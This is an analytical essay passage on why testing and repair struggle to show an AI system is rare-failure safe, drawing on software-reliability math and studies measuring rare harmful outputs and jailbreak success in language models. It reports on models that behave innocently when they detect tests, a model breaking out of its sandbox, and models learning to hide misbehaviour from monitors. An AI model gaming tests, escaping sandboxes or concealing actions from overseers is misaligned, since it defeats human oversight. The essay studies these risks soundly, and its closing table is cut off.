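An agent that works on a task for hours meets the conditions much more fully, because it tries one method after another until something succeeds.

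### When the loss is in the tail

Even if every fix removed the cause of the problem it addressed, debugging might still miss the failures that matter most. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argues in *What's Hard About Long Tails?* that fixing problems as they come up cannot deal with a long tail of rare cases if most of the value or loss lies in them.

Wentworth imagines a fire insurance company with revenue of $2.5 million a month. Claims are low in most months, but they reach around $5 million about once a year and around $25 million about once a decade. In general, claims of around $N$ million dollars occur once every $N^{1.5}$ months. He concludes that the company's expected profit in a random month is minus infinity.

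To see why, round claims to the nearest million. Claims of $N$ million arrive at a rate of $1/N^{1.5}$ a month, so they add $N/N^{1.5} = 1/\sqrt{N}$ million dollars to the average monthly cost. If the largest possible claim is $L$ million, the total is

$$\sum_{N=1}^{L}\frac{1}{\sqrt{N}} \approx 2\sqrt{L},$$

which grows without limit as $L$ grows.

Now suppose that after each big fire the company finds a way to prevent that sort of fire. The $5 million claims almost disappear within a few years, and the $25 million claims within a few decades. The company has eliminated 95% of fires, but its expected profit is still minus infinity, because it has removed only a finite part of an infinite expected loss.

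The result depends on what "around $N$ million" means. Suppose that claims of $N$ million *or more* occur once every $N^{1.5}$ months, with a minimum of $1 million. The average cost is then $3 million a month, and fires above $25 million account for only $0.6 million of it. A company that prevented all the smaller fires would turn an expected loss of $0.5 million a month into a profit of $1.9 million. The yearly and ten-yearly fires would be described the same way in both versions. Whether preventing the smaller fires makes the company profitable depends on how quickly fires become rarer as they get larger, and the company has the least data about the largest fires.

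Readers of the post objected that an insurer cannot lose more than it has insured. One suggested capping losses at $10 billion. Wentworth's rule would produce a loss that large once in a million months, or about 83,000 years. A cap makes the average finite, but not necessarily small. In the version with the infinite loss, the average cost under this cap would still be about $200 million a month.

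Wentworth agreed that most real losses are bounded, with threats to human survival as the main exception. He thinks long tails are usually hard because they contain many unrelated rare failures. If a self-driving car has 100 subsystems and any six can interact to cause a problem, he counts $100^6$, or a trillion, places where a problem could occur. That figure counts each set of six many times, but there are still about 1.2 billion distinct sets, far more than anyone could fix individually. One reader replied that possible failures are not necessarily likely ones, and that cars were still making simpler mistakes, such as taking a woman holding a bicycle for a woman riding one.

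Wentworth also claimed that early repairs can make matters worse by removing the "warning bells", the moderate fires that show something is wrong. But his example assumes that large fires are unrelated to moderate ones, in which case moderate fires give little warning of large ones. If the two do share causes, preventing moderate fires should also prevent some large ones.

How much rare failures matter depends on the use. Another reader pointed out that the big technology companies write buggy software, fix it as problems appear, and make a lot of money. Wentworth accepted the example but answered that these companies would have gone out of business years ago if even one bug in a hundred had killed somebody. The reader suggested that many products become valuable once their failure rate falls below some threshold, and that in some fields testing and repair can get it that low.

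Wentworth's example of a business that a single bad failure can ruin is Knight Capital, once the largest high-frequency trader in US shares. On 1 August 2012 somebody accidentally connected the real market to a component that generated random test orders. The company fixed the problem in about 45 minutes, but by then it had lost too much money to survive.

Most chatbot conversations are unlike Knight's trading. A harmful answer can contribute to a death, but it seldom harms thousands of people at once, so a repair that halves the number of harmful answers removes about half the total harm. There is no such obvious limit on the harm a single failure can do when an agent has access to a company's servers or a bank's payments.

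### Two rules that fit the same tests

The philosopher Marcus Arvan, in *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* (2025), doubts that tests can show a system to be safe. A language model might have learned to tell humans the truth, or it might have learned to tell them the truth only until it gains power over them at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then lie to achieve its goals. Both rules produce the same behaviour until that moment, so no earlier test can distinguish them. That date has passed, but the argument works for any later date. Arvan concludes that safety testing can at best create an illusion that developers have solved the problem.

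He is right that the tests can't distinguish the two rules, but the same is true of every inference from past to future. Every sunrise so far also fits a rule under which the sun stops rising next Tuesday. Lenat illustrated this with a puzzle in which people have to find the next number after 1, 1, 8, 1, 27, 1, 64, 1, 125, 1. Strictly, any number could follow, but most people answer 216, the next cube, because they assume that a simple pattern is more likely than a complicated one.

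A little probability theory shows where this leaves Arvan. Let $A$ be the honest rule, $B$ the rule that changes later, and $D$ a record of clean tests. Both rules predict $D$ equally well, so by Bayes' theorem

$$\frac{P(B \mid D)}{P(A \mid D)} = \frac{P(B)}{P(A)}.$$

The tests don't change the relative odds of $A$ and $B$, though they can rule out the many bad rules that would have shown up by now. The probability of $B$ depends on how likely training was to produce it, which we can't determine just from knowing that infinitely many rules like $B$ exist.

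Some readers of Armstrong's post thought training favours the simpler rule. One argued that neural networks tend to find fairly smooth, simple patterns first, so a network would sooner learn "don't break vases" than a list of colours. By the same reasoning, a network seems unlikely to learn a rule containing an arbitrary date. Another reader replied that the harmful rule is sometimes the simple one. If people reward a system by pressing a button, the rule "get the button pressed" may fit its training better than "do what people want".

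Training could plausibly produce another harmful rule, "behave well when someone is testing you", because a system that follows it gets good scores. MIRI's *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs* cites Schoen and colleagues (2025), who found models that recognised tests and acted innocently to pass ones they would otherwise have failed. This is much better evidence for Arvan's worry than the infinite number of possible rules. His own examples of misbehaviour are weaker support. Microsoft's "Sydney" chatbot openly threatened a philosophy professor within months of its release, which shows that testing had missed something but not that the chatbot had deliberately hidden this behaviour during testing.

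Researchers can also look inside the system, where a rule with a hidden trigger should look different from one without it. Arvan rejects this too, because any such evidence comes from a tiny share of possible situations. But if the two rules would make the network work differently inside, even limited evidence can change how likely each one is.

Arvan proposes treating AI systems as societies treat people, with policing, deterrence and social pressure. His own argument applies to this remedy too, since a law-abiding person's record also fits the rule "obey the law until nobody can stop me". Societies manage because they have some idea of how common people who follow that rule are, and because they limit what any one person can do.

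### The problem and the instance

Commenting on OpenAI's long-horizon model in 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, said he thinks that releasing systems and learning from their failures can work if developers use the failures "to spot the underlying problem". He expects the approach to end very badly if they instead "patch the marginal issue over and over".

Mowshowitz thinks the underlying problem in this case was that the model put finishing its task ahead of its instructions and the user's obvious intentions. He accepts that training the model to remember its instructions probably helped, but finds it hard to believe that the model broke out of its sandbox because it had forgotten that it wasn't supposed to. He also supports monitoring as one layer of protection, particularly if the monitor ends a session before the model has had many chances to learn what the monitor misses.

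OpenAI's published results don't show whether Mowshowitz is right about the cause, because they cover what the new safeguards caught. He had hoped to read that the model now rarely attempted such actions, which would have been evidence that its motive had changed. Even that evidence could be misleading, because training a model against the attempts its developers can see may teach it to hide them. He suggests that if such attempts are frequent, the right response may be to abandon the training run and rethink the approach, though he admits this currently looks like an unreasonably high standard.

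## How much failure remains after testing and repair

Mowshowitz objects to repairs that leave the cause of a failure in place. But even if every repair removed the cause completely and did no damage elsewhere, the developer could repair only the failures that somebody had seen, and rare failures can go unseen through a great deal of testing. Engineers worked out decades ago how much failure this leaves, mostly with aircraft, nuclear power stations and telephone exchanges in mind.

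### What a clean test record supports

Suppose a developer runs $n$ test conversations, picked at random from the kind of use the system will get, and sees no harmful answer. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean record is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}.$$

If a system fails on a small fraction $p$ of inputs, the chance that $n$ independent tests all pass is about $e^{-pn}$. This chance is 5% when $pn = \ln 20$, which is almost exactly 3. If the true failure rate were higher than $3/n$, the tests would have had a better than 95% chance of exposing at least one failure. So $n$ tests without a failure support, at 95% confidence, only the claim that the failure rate is below about $3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three.

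After 300 clean tests, a developer can claim a failure rate below 1%, and after a million, a rate below three in a million. A service with a billion conversations a day could stay below that rate and still have nearly 3,000 harmful ones daily. The true rate may be much lower, but a million tests aren't enough to establish that.

Claiming a failure rate below one in a billion with 95% confidence requires about three billion conversations without a failure. Reading one a minute without sleeping, a person would need about 5,700 years to check them. Higher confidence requires more tests. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) uses 99% confidence, which requires about 4,600 tests without a failure for a rate of one in a thousand and 46,000 for one in ten thousand. Engineers ran a test of the larger size on the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power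 station.

Aviation uses a software reliability standard close to a one-in-a-billion chance of failure. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers a flight-control system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for about ten billion hours between failures. Engineers would expect to wait 1.14 million years to see a single copy fail, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at the same time.

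Butler and Finelli then asked whether debugging would help. They used data from an experiment in which testers removed faults from six programs one at a time. In one program, the chance of failing on a given input was 98% after the first fix and 0.08% after the sixth. On a line fitted to these results, each fix divided the chance of failure by about four. If this trend continued, which is a generous assumption, the testers would have to remove 23 faults to meet the aviation standard, and they would wait about 340,000 years for the last one to cause a failure. Across the six programs, the wait for the last fault ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. Butler and Finelli concluded that nobody can establish this level of reliability by statistical testing, even if testers repair faults along the way.

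Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what somebody who knows nothing else about a program should expect after it has run for $t_0$ hours without failing. By their Bayesian calculation, the chance that it runs for another $t$ hours without failing is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

Without strong grounds for trusting a program before testing it, an engineer who has watched it run for some time without failing can give it only an even chance of lasting as long again. An even chance of a billion more hours would require a billion hours of running without failure first. Littlewood and Strigini considered what might justify trusting a program beforehand, including a good development process, a record of similar products, and a mathematical proof. They found that each adds some confidence, but nowhere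 near enough. In their view, engineers had to accept that nobody could validate such extreme reliability in systems that rely on complex software.

This conclusion is about what engineers can demonstrate before release, not whether very reliable software can exist. Littlewood notes that some systems have proved extremely reliable in service, and that the safety records of recent civil aircraft bore out their makers' earlier claims. But other competent engineers have made similar claims and been wrong, as with the Ariane V rocket.

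A chatbot's developer is also in a better position than an aircraft maker. The flight-control system handles about ten inputs a second, or 360,000 on a ten-hour flight, so a failure rate of one in a billion per flight means about three in a million billion per input. A chatbot's developer can set the standard per conversation and run huge numbers of conversations at once, so three billion tests would be expensive but wouldn't take a million years.

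In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini looked back at their earlier paper and agreed that cheap computing had made much longer tests feasible. They added that longer tests make other doubts more important, such as whether engineers can trust the test oracle, the procedure that decides whether each output is correct. The oracle for three billion conversations would have to be another AI system. If that system failed to recognise some kind of harm, three billion clean results would be no evidence that this kind was rare.

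### What perfect repair leaves behind

The rule of three applies to a system that doesn't change during the test. A developer who repairs each failure as soon as it appears should end up with a better system than the one they started with, and it's possible to calculate how much better.

Let fault $i$ produce a harmful conversation at a rate of $r_i$ per use, and suppose the developer removes it for good the first time it does so. (Tests count as uses here.) The chance that the fault has not yet shown itself after $t$ uses is about $e^{-r_i t}$. If it has shown itself, it's gone and contributes nothing. The expected failure rate after $t$ uses is therefore

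$$R(t) = \sum_i r_i\,e^{-r_i t}.$$

After a million uses, a fault that occurs once in a thousand uses has almost certainly appeared and been fixed. A fault that occurs once in a billion uses almost certainly remains, but it adds only one failure per billion uses. A fault that occurs once in a million uses has a 37% chance of remaining, so on average it adds 0.37 failures per million uses, which is 370 times as much as the once-in-a-billion fault.

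This middle case is the worst one. Differentiating $r e^{-rt}$ with respect to $r$ shows that the contribution is greatest when $r = 1/t$, where it equals $1/(et)$, with $e \approx 2.718$. No fault can contribute more than that on average, however common or rare it is. A system that started with $N$ faults therefore satisfies

$$R(t) \leq \frac{N}{et}.$$

This bound comes from Bishop and Bloomfield's 1996 paper, *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*. An engineer who can estimate the number of faults can use it to calculate a maximum failure rate for any later time, without waiting for failures and extrapolating from them. Bishop and Bloomfield compared the bound with records from real systems, including a telephone exchange to which they attributed 175 faults. The exchange sometimes ran more than ten times as long between failures as the predicted worst case.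 It did less well at some later points, apparently because newly installed exchanges had different configurations or patterns of use.

How quickly the failure rate falls depends on how the faults' rates are distributed. Suppose there are 1,000 faults and each occurs once in a million uses. Extensive testing would then remove almost all of the failures. At first, one use in 1,000 is harmful. If every fault that appears is repaired perfectly, the rate falls to about one in 2,700 after a million uses and about one in 22 million after ten million.

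Now suppose the rates spread evenly over a logarithmic scale. There are then as many faults with rates between one in a thousand and one in ten thousand as between one in a million and one in ten million. Let there be $c$ faults for every factor of $e$, or about $2.3c$ for every factor of ten. The number of faults with rates between $r$ and $r + dr$ is $c\,dr/r$, and the sum becomes

$$R(t) \approx \int_0^\infty r\,e^{-rt}\,\frac{c\,dr}{r} = c\int_0^\infty e^{-rt}\,dr = \frac{c}{t}.$$

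For a real system, the integral should cover only the range from the rarest fault to the most common one, instead of running from zero to infinity. The result is still close as long as the most common fault has had plenty of time to appear and the rarest has not.

Under this law, ten times as much use cuts the failure rate to a tenth, however much testing the developer has already done. When the developer has removed the faults that occur about once in a million uses, most of those that occur once in ten million remain. Further testing lowers the failure rate but doesn't bring it to zero, at least until use has reached the rarest faults in the system.

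The calculation assumes that the program has faults. But in *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects*, Bishop and Bloomfield (2002) found that a program simple enough to probably have none can have a high chance of running without failure for any length of time. A short shutdown routine might be that simple, but this would be hard to believe of a general-purpose chatbot.

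### Rare faults in ordinary software

Brady, Anderson and Ball (1999) argued in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species* that large programs generally do have such a wide spread of fault rates, and that the failure rate therefore normally falls as $c/t$ during debugging. They derived the failure rate first and inferred the spread from it, whereas Bishop and Bloomfield started by assuming a spread.

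The first part of their argument has a simple version. If repair is perfect, the failure rate never rises, so the expected number of faults found in $t$ tests is at least $t \cdot R(t)$, where $R(t)$ is the failure rate at the end. Testers can't find more than the $N$ faults present at the start, so $R(t) \leq N/t$. This ceiling is slightly looser than Bishop and Bloomfield's.

For the second part, Brady and colleagues used the mathematics of thermodynamics, with $1/t$ in place of temperature. They argued that in a large program $t \times R(t)$ stays close to a constant over a wide range, so the failure rate stays near $c/t$ as well as below a ceiling of that form. This step is less secure, because a program with 1,000 equally common faults stays below the ceiling, yet its failure rate eventually falls far faster than $c/t$. To rule out such cases, they appeal to the experience that large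 systems are very difficult to debug, which suggests that their faults aren't all alike.

The best-known measurements are from E. N. Adams, who studied problem reports for nine IBM software products in 1984. Littlewood reprints his estimates. Adams sorted the faults into eight classes by how long a fault would take to appear, from 19 months of running for the most common class to 5,000 years for the rarest. In every product, about a third of the faults were in the rarest class. In the first product, that class held 34% of the faults, the next rarest held 29%, the third held 18%, and so on down to 0.7% in the most common.

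Each class covers faults roughly three times rarer than the class before it, so an even logarithmic spread would put 12.5% of faults in each. The IBM faults are heavily concentrated in the rarer classes. Brady and colleagues point out that the distribution levels off there, close to the even spread needed for the failure rate to fall as $c/t$. Among the more common faults, the number of faults rises more steeply as they get rarer. With that steeper distribution, the failure rate falls only as $1/\sqrt{t}$, so ten times as much testing cuts it to about a third.

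A debugging record in Littlewood and Strigini fits this slower pattern. Testers of a command and control system had fixed 40 failures after 6,380 seconds of running, and the system then ran for an average of about 289 seconds between failures. After 130 failures and 74,364 seconds, the average was about 1,054 seconds. Total testing time had grown by a factor of 11.7, but the time between failures had grown by a factor of only 3.65, close to the square root of 11.7, which is 3.4. This record covers only one program, but Littlewood says every data set his research centre had analysed showed diminishing returns of some kind.

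Adams's figures also strongly support early repair. In the first IBM product, the two classes of faults with the highest failure rates held less than 2% of the faults. Multiplying each class's share of the faults by its failure rate shows that these two classes caused about two thirds of the failures, while the class with the lowest rate held 34% of the faults and caused less than 1% of the failures. Fixing the first few faults that appear therefore makes a product much better. But the remaining faults matter more when more people use the product, because a fault that appears once in 5,000 years on one machine will appear about once a year across 5,000 machines.

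There's some evidence that the long tail eventually thins out. *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 2003) reports Mullen's finding that a log-normal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, fits Adams's data better than the formula Adams had used. For the IBM products the bell was very wide, with a standard deviation between 2.6 and 3.5 in the natural logarithm of the rate. With a standard deviation of 3, the middle of the bell is fairly flat across a range in which bugs' failure rates differ by a factor of about 400, and $c/t$ is a good approximation to the overall failure rate while debugging works through that range. The overall rate falls more slowly before then and faster afterwards. If Mullen is right, continued debugging does eventually get past the long tail, though that may take an enormous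 amount of use.

Bishop and Bloomfield offer a reason why the failure rates of faults would form a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. A piece of code runs only if the program takes the branch leading to it at each of many decision points, so how often it runs is a product of many probabilities. Products of many independent quantities tend towards a log-normal distribution. In a program of about 10,000 lines written for the European Space Agency, they found that both how often pieces of code ran and the failure rates of known faults roughly followed this distribution.

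A neural network doesn't have branches in this sense, so their explanation doesn't apply directly. But a harmful conversation may also need several things to coincide, such as an unusual subject, a user in a particular state of mind, an odd turn of phrase, and an unlucky sample from the model's partly random output (the chance of such a sample for a given input is that input's elicitation probability). A wide spread is therefore plausible for chatbots too, but the argument rests on analogy until somebody measures the spread on language models.

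The constant $c$ is the number of uses multiplied by the remaining failure rate, so the older data give rough values for it. In Butler and Finelli's main example, each fix divided the failure rate by about four, giving a $c$ of about 0.7. For their six small programs, $c$ ranges from about 0.3 to 1.8. In the command and control system, with each second of running counted as a use, the product rose from 22 to 70 during testing. A system that people use for almost everything presumably has more ways to fail than any of these.

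### A billion conversations a day

To illustrate with hypothetical numbers, let $c = 10$, and suppose the developer runs a million test conversations and perfectly repairs every fault they expose. The remaining failure rate is $10/1{,}000{,}000$, or one in 100,000. If the public then has a billion conversations a day with the system and the developer makes no further repairs, about 10,000 conversations a day will be harmful.

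If instead the developer goes on repairing each fault the instant it appears, the rate keeps falling as people use the system. The expected number of harmful conversations between use $t_0$ and use $t_1$ is

$$\int_{t_0}^{t_1}\frac{c}{t}\,dt = c\ln\frac{t_1}{t_0}.$$

On the first day total use goes from 1 million to 1,001 million, which gives $10 \ln 1{,}001 \approx 69$ harmful conversations. On the second day it goes from 1,001 million to 2,001 million, which gives about 7. More than half of the first day's 69 happen within an hour of release. If the even spread continued far enough, there would be about 128 in the first year, with a new one roughly every five weeks by the end of it.

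The fall in daily failures from 10,000 to 7 supports the case for repair. But each of the 69 failures on the first day comes from a different fault, so better repairs could not have prevented any of them. Only more testing before release could have done that, and even with ten million tests instead of one million, there would still be about 46 failures on the first day.

The result is very sensitive to how quickly the developer acts and how much the developer notices:

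| What the developer does after release | Harmful conversations, day 1 | Day 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no repairs | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Notices every failure and repairs it instantly | 69 | 7 |
| Notices every failure, but installs the repairs at midnight | 10,000 | 10 |
| Notices one failure in ten and repairs it instantly | 462 | 69 |
| Notices one failure in a hundred and repairs it instantly | 2,398 | 647 |

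The last two rows are calculated for a developer who notices every failure during testing but only a fixed share $q$ of failures in public use. After $u$ public conversations the failure rate is $c/(t_0 + qu)$, so in the long run it is $1/q$ times as high as with perfect detection. Bishop and Bloomfield found that their ceiling scales the same way when engineers need to see several failures before they can diagnose a fault.

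The most common remaining faults do most of their damage right after release, so a day's delay in repairs makes a large difference on the first day and hardly any on the second. This supports OpenAI's practice of releasing to a small group first. If only a million conversations took place on the first day, the same overnight repairs would limit that day's harm to about ten conversations.

### Five assumptions

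Perfect debugging, as calculated here, rests on five assumptions. People who trust repair and people who don't can both accept the arithmetic. They disagree about how nearly the assumptions hold for AI systems, so evidence on these points decides the dispute:

- The developer notices every failure. Austin's school buses carried cameras, but usually the only witness to a chatbot conversation is the user, who may not recognise the harm or may be the one asking for it.
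- Every fix is complete and adds no new fault. If 1% of the faults in the example resisted all repair, they alone would produce about 100 harmful conversations a day indefinitely. New faults are a further problem. Bishop and Bloomfield argue that they matter little in the long run, because continued use exposes them too. Littlewood and Strigini reply in effect that the long run may come too late for a safety-critical system, since there is no limit to how much worse a single bad fix can make it. They also cite evidence that some large programs stop improving, because each new fix is as likely to do harm as good.
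- Use stays the same. Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, gives the example of a program with two equally long branches. Testers send 99% of the runs that reach the fork down one branch, and users later divide evenly between the two. The ceiling on the failure rate rises about 17-fold, although nobody has touched the program.
- Nobody chooses inputs in order to cause a failure. The rates $r_i$ describe how often people run into faults by accident. A fault that ordinary users meet once in a billion conversations may take a deliberate searcher an afternoon to find.
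- A first occurrence is tolerable. The developer learns of each fault from the harm it does, which may be acceptable for a rude answer but would not have saved Knight Capital. Aviation's standard reflects this concern. By Littlewood and Strigini's reckoning, a critical system that fails once in a billion hours still has about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft is likely to have many such systems.

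## Measuring rare failures in language models

The calculation for perfect debugging gives each fault a single rate, the chance that it causes harm in one use. In a language model, that rate depends on how often people send a particular input and how often the model answers it harmfully. The same input may get a harmful answer only some of the time because the model's output is partly random.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a paper mostly by researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, call the second part the elicitation probability. For an input $x$ and a behaviour $B$ it is

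$$p(x) = \Pr[B(o) = 1],$$

where $o$ is an output sampled from the model's answers to $x$, and $B(o)$ is 1 if the output shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. If an input's elicitation probability is one in 10,000, a single trial will look safe 99.99% of the time.

Suppose people send $n$ inputs with elicitation probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, and the model answers each once. The chance of at least one harmful answer, which Jones and colleagues call the aggregate risk, is

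$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i).$$

If a model has a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to each of a million independent inputs, the probability of at least one harmful answer is $1-(1-10^{-6})^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 1 - 1/e$, or about 63%. The expected number of harmful answers is exactly one, but the actual number will sometimes be two or three and sometimes zero.

When each input has only a small chance of producing a harmful answer, the aggregate risk depends almost entirely on the sum of those chances. One input with a 1% chance adds as much risk as 10,000 inputs with a one-in-a-million chance each. A developer could find the first input with a few hundred samples and patch it, but would probably never see any of the others fail in testing.

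### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much harmful behaviour a test can miss if it checks only one answer per request. They gave five openly available, safety-trained models 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a benchmark for testing whether models refuse, without using any jailbreak. They first took each model's "greedy" answer, built by always choosing the most likely next word-piece, and then sampled 10,000 answers to every request. A separate model scored the answers from 0 to 1, and they counted scores of 0.75 or more as harmful.

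| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

These are small models, and the numbers depend on the judge. With 10,000 answers per request, a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would find at least one "harmful" answer to about 63% of requests, even if the model never misbehaved. The Olmo results suggest that the judge usually makes fewer mistakes than that, since it flagged none of the 10,000 answers to 82% of the requests. It could still make more mistakes on models that word their refusals differently, and Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judges of this kind are fallible.

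### Why the last requests hold out so long

The share of requests that received a harmful answer kept rising as Angell and colleagues drew more samples. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains the shape such curves often take. It uses data from an earlier study in which attackers repeatedly tried to jailbreak models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, on 159 harmful requests.

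If each attempt at a request has probability $p$ of producing a harmful answer, the chance that the model stays safe through $k$ independent attempts is about $e^{-pk}$, which falls exponentially with $k$. If $p$ is 1%, only about one in 23,000 runs of 1,000 attempts would produce no harmful answer. For most models, however, the share of all requests that had not yet produced a harmful answer fell much more slowly, roughly as a power of $k$.

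Both can be true because the requests differ. Those with a high $p$ give way early, which leaves the ones with a very low $p$. If the density of requests near $p=0$ is $Cp^{\,b-1}$, the share still holding out after many attempts is

$$\int_0^\infty e^{-pk}\,C p^{\,b-1}\,dp = C\,\Gamma(b)\,k^{-b},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, a constant once $b$ is fixed. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse: under mild conditions, a power law in $k$ requires a distribution of this kind near zero. The mathematics is almost the same as for the $c/t$ law in ordinary debugging.

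With $b = 0.3$, for example, making ten times as many attempts would halve the share of requests on which every attempt had failed. Of the requests on which the first 10,000 attempts failed, half would have a successful attempt in the next 90,000, so 10,000 failures would be fairly weak evidence that later attempts on any one request would also fail. Llama 3 8B didn't follow a power law, because the attackers succeeded on every request within their budget, which left no group of very resistant requests to slow the decline.

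### Forecasting the worst input

Jones and colleagues tried to use a small test to predict how bad the worst input in a large deployment would be. For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 questions designed to draw out dangerous information. The researchers put these questions to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku, and the two base models behind them. Sampling enough answers would have taken a lot of compute, so in most experiments they calculated the probability that a model would produce one specific sentence containing the information.

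They then took 100, 500 or 1,000 of the questions and forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The method first converts each probability into a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises as $p$ rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with records and rare extremes, suggests that for many distributions the share $S(\psi)$ of inputs above a high score follows

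$$\ln S(\psi) \approx b - a\psi.$$

Jones and colleagues fitted this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extended it. On the extended line, one input in $n$ scores above $(\ln n + b)/a$. Each tenfold increase in the number of inputs therefore adds the same amount to the score, which is equivalent to multiplying $-\ln p$ by the same fraction. If the highest probability were $10^{-12}$ among 100 inputs and $10^{-8}$ among 1,000, the forecast would be about $10^{-5.3}$ among 10,000 and $10^{-3.6}$ among 100,000.

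The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50. A simpler baseline, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was off by 2.4, a factor of about 250. The baseline also underestimated the danger in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the main method. Underestimates are worse than overestimates here because they make a model look safer than it is.

An error of a factor of 50 is relatively small here, because the probability of one exact sentence can be extremely small and the values in this experiment spanned tens of powers of ten. When Jones and colleagues used 900 questions to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten. They also used 1,000 test questions to forecast the aggregate risk for up to 500,000, with an average error of 1.3 powers of ten. The aggregate risk could be high even when no single question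 had a high elicitation probability.

Two other experiments came closer to ordinary behaviour. In one, the researchers sampled real answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a telling keyword. They correctly predicted 75% of the time whether at least one question would get the keyword in more than half its answers. In the other, they gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 sets of standing instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Their forecast of the highest probability of a bad choice was off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. The researchers acknowledge that a multiple-choice answer may not match what a model would do in an open-ended task.

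The most important limit is that Jones and colleagues assume test inputs and real inputs come from the same distribution. Their forecasts don't cover what happens when people start asking different kinds of questions or attackers adapt to the model's refusals. A line fitted to ten points is also sensitive to which questions are in the test. The largest deployments they simulated were only 1,000 times the size of the test. They expect the method to extend to billions of inputs, but going from 1,000 test inputs to a billion real ones means extending the line by six powers of ten, twice as far as they checked.

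### Sampling from an unsafe copy

A developer with access to a model's weights can measure a small elicitation probability with far fewer samples by first making an unsafe copy of the model. Angell and colleagues did this by averaging the difference between the model's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples, then adding a multiple of that average to its activity while it wrote. The altered copy gives harmful answers much more readily.

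To recover the original model's rate, they weight each harmful answer by how much less likely the original was to write it. If $P$ is the original, $Q$ the copy, and $o_1, \dots, o_k$ are answers sampled from the copy, the estimate is

$$\hat p(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{P(o_j \mid x)}{Q(o_j \mid x)}\,B(o_j).$$

Suppose the copy gives one harmful answer half the time and the original gives it once in 20,000 tries. Each appearance in the copy's samples counts as 1/10,000, and the answer appears in half of them, so the estimate is 1/20,000, which matches the original's rate. Statisticians call this importance sampling. It works badly if the copy is too unlike the original, because a few answers then determine nearly all of the estimate. Angell and colleagues therefore blended the two models, or switched to the original after the first few word-pieces, and searched automatically for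 the best settings.

Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. But they could check the method against only 10,000 ordinary samples per request, too few to confirm the smallest estimates, such as five in a trillion. If the copy rarely produces some kind of harm that the original occasionally does, the estimate will usually be too low. The experiments covered only single exchanges with models that don't reason at length before answering.

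Because these estimates take less computation, they made it practical to test how much wording matters. Grok-3 wrote 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests, without trying to trick the model being tested. Llama-3.1-8B had an estimated one-in-eight-million chance of answering a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but a 28% chance when a rewording asked about encouraging "xenophobic stances". This was the most dangerous of the 25 versions, so a typical rewording changes the estimate less. Even so, a developer who samples one wording thousands of times learns little about how the model handles the topic.

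In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri blended the original model with its unsafe copy in varying proportions. The logarithm of the rate of harmful answers fell in roughly a straight line as the blend approached the original, so they measured the rate where harm was common and extended the line to the original model. For Qwen 3 4B, this identified the requests that would get a harmful answer within 100,000 tries about as well as ordinary sampling did with up to 30 times as many samples. This result shows how well the method ranks requests, not how accurately it estimates each rate, and they warn that the straight line may not hold in other settings.

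### Failure rates in ordinary use

Researchers chose or generated the questions in all these experiments, so the questions may not represent ordinary use. System cards, the safety reports that companies publish with their models, often have the same problem. In its card for the GPT-5.6 preview, OpenAI reports error rates on conversations selected for being difficult and warns that they aren't representative of average traffic. It gives the same warning for GPT-5.5 Instant.

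For GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI added a pilot estimate based on ordinary conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), describe the method and compare its forecasts with what happened after release. They took real conversations with the previous model, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next response. An automated grader then counted violations. After release they ran the same grader on the new model's real responses, which gives something rare, a developer's published failure rates for actual use. The table shows them per 100,000 responses:

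| Kind of disallowed content | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 69.4 | 53.0 | 88.7 | 110.2 | 92.1 |
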